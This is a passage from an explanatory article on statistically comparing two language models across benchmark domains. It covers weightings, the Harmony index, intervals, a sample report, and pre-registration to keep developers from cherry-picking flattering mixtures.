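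The hundredfold saving won't carry over to every test. It came from a comparison of two models about 10 points apart across 57 domains, and Hait points out that sharper stratified methods exist for evaluators who need only one overall gap. Early stopping can also take more questions than a planned test. In a simulation with a true gap of 7.3 points, a single planned test needed about 403 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, while the pooled design stopped at a median of 965. If the evaluator has a good idea of the gap and can run the planned test, fixing the number of questions in advance may well require fewer of them.

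### Ways to summarise the results

A full table of domain scores and mixtures loses the least information. With 57 subjects, though, few people will read it, and unless it includes question counts, a score from 20 questions looks as firm as one from 1,000. Shorter summaries favour different models:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Range over the four mixtures | 68.5 to 76.0 | 69.8 to 72.2 |
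| Score in the weakest domain | 64 | 68 |
| Random mixtures won, all equally likely | 59% | 41% |
| Harmony index, original domain sizes | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The range does not show whether the models' scores rise and fall together. Two models can both have wide ranges because one domain is hard, yet rank in the same order at every mixture.

The minimum score across domains depends heavily on chance when there are many domains. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of ten domains with 100 questions apiece, its lowest observed score will average about 63%. Testing the same model on more domains, or with fewer questions in each, will make its worst domain look weaker.

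The share of random mixtures that a model wins counts a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 8. A's 59% is also easy to misread as the probability that A is the better model, when it is the share of mixtures A wins, calculated as if the estimated gaps were exact.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose the Harmony index, which measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark. Let $\mu$ be the model's question-weighted average. Each domain gets a closeness value $c_k$, which falls as the domain score moves away from $\mu$, and a share $p_k$ that combines closeness with size:

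$$c_k = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s_k-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{w_k c_k}{\sum_j w_j c_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The index $H$ is 1 when all the shares are equal and near 0 when one domain accounts for almost all of the total. The bandwidth $b$ is 1.48 times the median distance of the domain scores from their median, with a minimum of 2 points.

For A, the median score is 70 and the median distance from it is 6, so $b$ is 8.9 points. Code is 12 points below A's average of 76, so its closeness is 0.16, compared with 0.63 for maths and law. The shares are 70% maths, 6% code and 23% law, which gives 0.69.

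The index falls when domains differ in size, so even a model with the same score in all three domains of this test would get 0.86. The index also barely reflects how large the differences in score are, because the bandwidth grows with them. A model scoring 79, 70 and 73 has deviations half the size of A's and gets the same 0.69.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they grouped the questions for which it predicted similar words, rather than using existing subject labels. They then removed questions that resembled many others, which usually raised Harmony. Accuracy often changed significantly on benchmarks that started with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, but mostly changed little on those that started high. They had removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, which could have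 explained the difference, but it remained when they removed the same proportion from every benchmark. The grouping method matters only moderately, since fixed groups based on the questions' text gave Harmony values that correlated at 0.90 with the originals.

A model can have a higher overall score than another but lower Harmony. On a test of following instructions, Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-4B by 80.1 to 76.3, but its Harmony was 0.799 against 0.818. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony alongside accuracy, as a complement to domain scores. It can be a reason to look more closely at the domains, but it can't show which of two models is better, because a model that is equally bad at everything scores as well as one that is equally good.

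The closer look should also include the number of questions in each subdomain. In college physics, where Harmony was lower than in college biology, the smaller Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-14B on special relativity, 71.4% to 57.1%. Those percentages would be consistent with 5 and 4 correct answers out of 7.

### A model report for A and B

The report first states that both models answered the same 1,000 questions once, with the same prompt format. A and B are finished products, so the report doesn't need to include results from repeated training runs. The evaluator named the company's target as the primary comparison before seeing any answers.

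| Domain | Questions | A | B | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 600 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 101 | 53 |
| Code | 200 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 21 | 29 |
| Law | 200 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 24 | 26 |

The primary comparison has an ordinary 95% interval. The other comparisons use the wider limit of 2.80 standard errors, which covers every mixture of three domains at once.

| Mixture (maths / code / law) | A | B | A's lead | Interval |
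|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's target (15 / 55 / 30)** | 68.5 | 69.8 | −1.3 | −5.7 to +3.1 |
| Question-weighted (60 / 20 / 20) | 76.0 | 72.2 | +3.8 | −0.6 to +8.2 |
| Equal domains | 72.0 | 71.0 | +1.0 | −4.0 to +6.0 |
| Worst case, no share more than doubled (20 / 40 / 40) | 70.0 | 70.4 | −0.4 | −6.1 to +5.3 |
| Maths only | 82.0 | 74.0 | +8.0 | +2.3 to +13.7 |
| Code only | 64.0 | 68.0 | −4.0 | −13.9 to +5.9 |
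| Law only | 70.0 | 71.0 | −1.0 | −10.9 to +8.9 |

The next figure to report is the smallest reweighting that changes the models' order. Moving 11 percentage points of weight from code to maths removes B's lead at the company's target mixture, while removing A's lead at the question-weighted mixture takes a move of 32 points from maths to code.

The conclusion can then be two sentences long:

> Model A is better at maths, and the test does not establish a difference in code or law. Model B scored 1.3 points higher on the company's mixture, but the data are compatible with either model being ahead.

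If the true gap at the target mixture is 1.3 points, a new test with the same mixture would need about 11,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The company might reasonably decide that detecting such a small difference isn't worth the expense and choose a model by price or speed.

### Whether many mixtures help authors pick a flattering one

Authors who report seven comparisons can emphasise whichever one most favours their model, and developers are under pressure to make their models look good. Biderman and colleagues, who write of evaluations that "they are advertisements", describe choosing favourable tasks as one common response to this pressure.

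Even when evaluators publish a single average, they could have tried several weightings and kept one without readers knowing. Naming the primary mixture in a dated public plan commits them before they see the results, and the wider intervals protect readers if they promote a different mixture. For example, B's developer could advertise a 4-point lead in code, but the table would show an interval from −13.9 to +5.9 beside it.

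With the two right-hand columns of the domain table and the question counts, readers can compute the lead and its standard error at any weights, including mixtures that the authors left out. This doesn't require publishing the questions.

Authors can still gain an advantage by merging domains, because this changes what equal weights mean. Readers could not detect the merging from counts for the merged groups. The plan must therefore fix the domains and the list of benchmarks as well as the weights. When authors have already explored the data freely, Hait recommends confirming the result on held-out questions.
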